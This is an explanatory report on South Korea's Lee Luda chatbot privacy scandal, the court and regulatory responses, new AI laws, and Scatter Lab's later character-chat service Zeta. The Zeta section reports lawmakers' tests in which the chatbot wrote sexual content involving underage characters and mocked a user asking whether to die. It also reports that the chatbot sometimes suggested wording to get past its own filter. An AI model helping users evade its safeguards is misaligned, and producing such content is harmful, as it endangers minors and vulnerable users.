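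Only people who applied to join the lawsuit can collect, although English-language accounts call it a class action, which could suggest that everyone affected will receive money. The lowest award, 100,000 won, is almost 600 times the regulator's penalty of 172 won per user. But if all of the about 300 original applicants had received the highest award, Scatter Lab would have owed only 120 million won, slightly more than the regulator's total penalty. If all 600,000 users had won the lowest award, it would have owed 60 billion won, more than nine times what it had raised before the scandal. The company was fortunate that so few people sued. Few people go to court for 100,000 won, and most users had probably never seen their own words in a screenshot.

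Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal. A higher court could still accept the research defence or change the awards.

### How the law has moved since

On 18 July 2025, five weeks after the judgment, the Supreme Court decided a case that bears on this defence, though it didn't involve a chatbot. In October 2020 a mobile phone customer had told the operator not to pseudonymise their data for research, statistics or archiving, and the operator had refused. Five customers sued. PIPA gives people the right to demand that a company stop processing their data, and the Seoul High Court held that this right covered pseudonymisation. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. It reasoned that PIPA defines pseudonymisation separately from processing, that disguising data lowers the risk to the people concerned, and that parliament had introduced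 the rule to encourage the use of data.

The ruling helps companies that pseudonymise their data well, because customers cannot block that step in advance. It does not help Scatter Lab, since the district court found that the company had not pseudonymised the messages sufficiently. For people like Haneul, the quality of pseudonymisation now matters more, because a company that does it properly does not have to ask them first.

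Parliament then addressed the problem Shin & Kim had raised. On 20 August 2026 it passed an amendment that lets companies develop AI with personal data they have lawfully collected, but only where pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be good enough and the project meets a public or social need. The PIPC must approve each use and companies must take extra precautions, according to MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development* (2026). The law firm BKL explains in *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) that the original form and context of text, speech and images often directly affect how well a model performs.

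The amendment will for the first time let companies use original, undisguised data for AI without consent and for purposes beyond the one it was collected for (Min, *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, 2026). *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025) describes the idea behind the bills as replacing the individual's consent with the regulator's decision. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so it cannot apply before 2027.

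Lee Luda would probably not have qualified under the amendment. Scatter Lab would have had to make its case to the PIPC before it began. It could have argued that lonely people need company and that a chatbot trained on disguised messages would sound stilted, but the regulator would have had good reason to refuse a plan to send strangers' love messages to the public. The amendment also covers only lawfully collected data, which would exclude messages from children whose parents had not agreed.

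## What did Korea change afterwards, and has it worked?

On 13 January 2021, the day after the chatbot went offline, four civic groups urged the PIPC to investigate Scatter Lab thoroughly and punish it severely. According to Choi, in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, the groups were Lawyers for a Democratic Society (known as Minbyun), People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Progress Network Center and the Information Rights Research Institute. They argued that PIPA requires separate consent for each item, and that Science of Love had instead used a line about logging in. They also asked for "realistic and clear legal norms" to control AI, saying that ethical conduct should not depend on a company's goodwill.

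The groups got their investigation, but their statement probably didn't cause it, since the PIPC's spokesman announced the inquiry the same day (Lee, 2021, *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe*). The PIPC also sided with them on the argument about logging in when it ruled that April, but the penalty was not severe.

Their demand for binding rules on AI went beyond the PIPC's powers. The commission could penalise Scatter Lab for misusing people's messages, but not for the chatbot's hateful replies. South Korea relied mostly on voluntary codes to address that kind of harm over the next five years.

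### Standards, checklists and guidelines

The science ministry published the national AI ethics standards on 23 December 2020, the day Scatter Lab released the chatbot, so they were not a response to the scandal. The government had promised such standards a year earlier. They consist of three principles (human dignity, the common good of society and the proper purpose of technology) and ten requirements, one of which is that developers should use data only for its intended purpose and minimise bias. Lee Luda therefore conflicted with the standards from the day they were published, but the conflict had no consequences for Scatter Lab because the standards were voluntary.

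The ministry's May 2021 strategy for trustworthy AI named Lee Luda among the incidents that had worried the public. It offered companies technical support, better training data and voluntary certification, and promised ethics education. The strategy could help start-ups that wanted to behave well, but it imposed no new duties.

The PIPC's self-checklist for AI services is more closely tied to the case. It was published on 31 May 2021, a month after the penalty, and its 16 items and 54 questions cover the stages from planning a service to destroying the data. The checklist is voluntary, but many of its questions restate duties under PIPA, which is binding. A developer who answered them honestly in 2020 would have had to consider whether users would understand "new service development" to include a chatbot.

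The National Human Rights Commission had taken up AI before Lee Luda existed. In its opinion on an early bill to promote the AI industry, the commission warned of discrimination and surveillance and asked parliament to add protections, according to Park's *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. Lee's *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology* reports that the civic groups that petitioned the commission in February 2021 asked for policy recommendations as well as an investigation. In 2022 the commission, which can only make recommendations, issued human rights guidelines for AI that advise assessing a system's effects on human rights. The petition may have added some urgency to work the commission had already begun.

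In August 2025 the PIPC added a guide to handling personal data in generative AI, which covers a project from choosing its purpose to managing the finished system. It is also not binding, but a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to treat the PIPC's guidance as mandatory because the regulator routinely rewards companies in enforcement decisions when they can document that they followed it. Voluntary guidance therefore has some force in privacy matters, but no comparable regulator backs the ethics standards.

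### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, is the law closest to what the groups demanded. It took effect on 22 January 2026. The incident was at most part of the reason for the law, since lawmakers had been proposing AI bills before Scatter Lab released the chatbot.

The act requires companies to tell people when a product uses generative AI and to label what it produces. It sets heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for "high-impact" systems in listed fields, including health care, hiring and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a third of what Scatter Lab paid in 2021, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act still allows, but does not require, the government to publish ethical principles and companies to set up ethics committees.

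The AI Basic Act would not have prevented much of what happened in 2021. Lee Luda's users knew they were talking to a program, and many were trying to find out what it would do. Chatbots for small talk are also not on the act's list of high-impact fields. In October 2026 a lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, asked for age checks, parental consent and a procedure for dangerous conversations with chatbots. Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the media and communications regulator, agreed in principle and promised to work on amending either the network law or the AI Basic Act, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"*. His promise suggests that the act does not already deal with the problem.

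### An order to destroy a model

Privacy enforcement did become much tougher. In January 2025 the PIPC ruled on Kakao Pay, a mobile wallet that had sent data on 40 million users to the Chinese payment company Alipay without proper notice or consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model for Apple that scored how likely customers were to be short of money. The PIPC imposed fines of 8.3 billion won and ordered Alipay to erase the model, according to the IAPP analysis.

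The fines were 80 times Scatter Lab's penalty, but they come to about 207 won per user, compared with 172 won in 2021. The order to erase the model is the bigger change. A company that has to delete only the data keeps the model trained on it, and so keeps most of what it gained. Having to delete the model as well gives companies much less reason to take the data.

Scatter Lab gave up its model voluntarily in 2021, so it could set its own terms, and users had to trust the company to decide what to delete and to report the deletion truthfully. When a regulator orders deletion, it decides what the company must delete and can penalise it for not complying. Still, few companies would have voluntarily given up the main product of several years' work, as Scatter Lab did.

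### What Scatter Lab changed

Scatter Lab released Luda 2.0 in October 2022, after months of public tests. The new version generated its replies instead of picking them from a database. This was the most important fix, because a generative model is far less likely to repeat a private message from its training data than a program that retrieves stored messages. The company also said it had pseudonymised the conversations this time before training on them.

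A second program now checked conversations for sexual, insulting and discriminatory language, and the company warned or blocked users who persisted. Scatter Lab reported that more than 99% of the replies in its tests were safe, by its own definition of safe. That rate is good for a single conversation but less reassuring for a popular service. If one reply in 200 were unsafe, someone who received 100 replies a day would see an unsafe one every other day on average.

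Scatter Lab published an ethics code and, with a government research institute, a checklist for chatbot developers based on the national standards. These changes dealt with the actual causes of the leak and of many of the hateful replies. But the company had designed them for a character that it wrote and controlled itself, and its next big product worked differently.

### Zeta and its young users

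On Zeta, Scatter Lab's current service, users choose from many fictional characters or invent their own, along with a setting and a plot. The model then writes the story with them as they chat. The company can inspect a character before publishing it, but not the conversations users will later have with it.

Zeta has far more users than Lee Luda ever had. *AI챗봇 미성년 캐릭터 성폭력 묘사에 필터 우회법까지 제시* (강, 2026) reports that it had 1.48 million monthly users at the end of September 2026, of whom 380,000 were 19 or younger, according to figures that Hwang Jung-a, a lawmaker of the ruling Democratic Party, obtained from Scatter Lab. Hwang's office also tested Zeta's "safe mode", which applies the same standard to teenagers and to adults who have not verified their age. In scenarios with underage characters, Zeta produced conversations depicting sexual violence, sexual exploitation and blackmail.

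The filter blocked about 200 messages during the test, and the harmful ones got through after the testers had repeatedly tried to evade it. When the filter stopped a conversation, the chatbot sometimes suggested wording that would get past it, so a teenager needed persistence more than skill, though the company could fairly say that most people don't use Zeta this way. Scatter Lab knew from 2021 that people would test its limits and share what worked, which is why Hwang's office kept the methods secret.

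Scatter Lab responded that it took the matter seriously. It tightened the filter and introduced penalties for repeated attempts: a warning, then a suspension of the conversation, then a reset. It promised more by the end of the year, including age ratings, monthly tests in which staff try to break the safeguards, a model that refuses to help users evade the filter, and a detector that takes the context of a conversation into account. The detector is a little surprising as a new promise, because one of Lee Luda's main faults had been a filter that checked words but missed their context. Hwang thanked the company for acting quickly and asked the government to help start-ups with safety.

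Another lawmaker, Kim Sun-min, presented a test of safe modes at a parliamentary audit on 12 October. In one conversation, a user asked whether they should die, and the chatbot mocked them and later wrote scenes of the user's death and memorial. 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'*, name three services that Kim criticised, including Zeta, but don't say which one produced this exchange. Zeta refers users to a counselling service only after it repeatedly detects such language from them.

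A chatbot answers a teenager who asks whether to die, which makes it different from the dark novels teenagers read, even if its replies are also fiction, as defenders of these services could argue. Many teenagers also take chatbots' answers seriously. In a survey reported in *AI 챗봇에 빠진 청소년들…한국은 안전장치 '부재'* (이, 2026), three in four Korean teenagers had acted on a chatbot's answer or seriously considered doing so. The survey covers chatbots of all kinds, and much of the advice was probably harmless.

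### Three hours a day

On 12 October Scatter Lab also announced that it would limit young users to three hours a day and 100,000 won (about $70) a month. Both limits are to start in South Korea by the end of 2026, and they apply to users aged 19 and under, according to 이데일리's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026). Wrtn Technologies, which runs the rival service Crack, had announced the same two limits in September, so Scatter Lab's may not have been a reaction to Hwang's findings, despite the timing. 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다*, reports that Scatter Lab had been discussing such measures with ministries and other companies.

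The three-hour limit is generous. Lee Ju-hee told the audit that people had spent 110 million hours on Zeta in February 2026, more than twice as long as on ChatGPT, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지⋯플랫폼 책임 도마(종합)*. If Zeta had about as many users then as in September, the average user spent about 2 hours and 40 minutes a day on it, so the limit would not affect a teenager with average habits. It would help the heaviest users, who may need it most, but it would not change what the chatbot writes during the permitted three hours.

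Parliament had summoned Kim Jong-yoon, who now runs Scatter Lab with a co-chief executive, to answer questions on 12 October. Kim stayed away because of a trip abroad, and missed a second audit on 23 October for a forum in Japan, as 이 reports. A committee had also called Kim in 2025 over sexual and violent content on Zeta, but that session broke down before Kim's turn. The company said the second trip was arranged beforehand, which may well be true. Going was still a poor choice for a chief executive who said that same month that Scatter Lab would take an active part in discussions about protecting users, and who had answered critics in person in 2021.

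On 17 November Scatter Lab announced a "trust and safety" team that reports directly to Kim. The company is assigning half of its main AI developers to models that check content and conversations, according to 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*. This is a more serious commitment than the time limit because it takes developers away from new features and addresses the conversations themselves. It is too early to know whether it will work.

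### Was goodwill enough?

The argument for voluntary rules is that they can change quickly. Scatter Lab altered its filter within days of Hwang's test, while a bill would have taken months or years. The authorities were no faster. Kim Sun-min found that 76 of 119 complaints about character chatbots were still under review, and some had waited 494 days, since about June 2025.

But Scatter Lab made these changes after a lawmaker had tested its product and was about to publish the results. The company already had an ethics code, a checklist and the experience of one national scandal, yet a parliamentary office could still find failures in its safe mode. The voluntary codes probably made Luda 2.0 better than its predecessor, but they did not ensure that the company found Zeta's faults before outsiders did. Civic groups had pointed out this weakness in 2021.

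In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) found something similar in 43 disputes over AI in various countries. Success was often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a first victory, while the company or government is carrying out its promises. South Korea had a privacy regulator to do this for personal data, but it relied on journalists, charities and the occasional lawmaker to do it for what chatbots said.

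In October, the commission that reviews broadcasting and online content met 15 chatbot operators and showed them examples of sexual images and dialogue. It then notified Scatter Lab, Wrtn and others that it might classify their services as media harmful to young people, which would legally require them to keep minors from accessing the classified material. As of 17 November, it was still collecting the companies' replies.

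Apple acted sooner, and new users have been unable to download Zeta from its App Store since 7 November, though existing users can keep using the app and new users can use the website. Scatter Lab thinks this has to do with standards for protecting users abroad, but says Apple has not given it a specific reason. On 16 November Apple announced a minimum age of 18 for apps whose virtual companions engage in sexual or romantic conversation. If Apple removed Zeta for the same reason, a foreign company's app store rules have so far restricted the service more than any Korean law on AI.

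The content commission also wants operators to verify ages through users' mobile phones instead of letting them type in an age. This would be much harder for a 13-year-old to get around. But users would have to prove who they are before having some of their most private conversations, on a service whose owner the PIPC has already penalised for misusing such conversations. If parliament makes these checks compulsory, it should also require companies to keep the proof of age separate from the chats and delete it after checking it.
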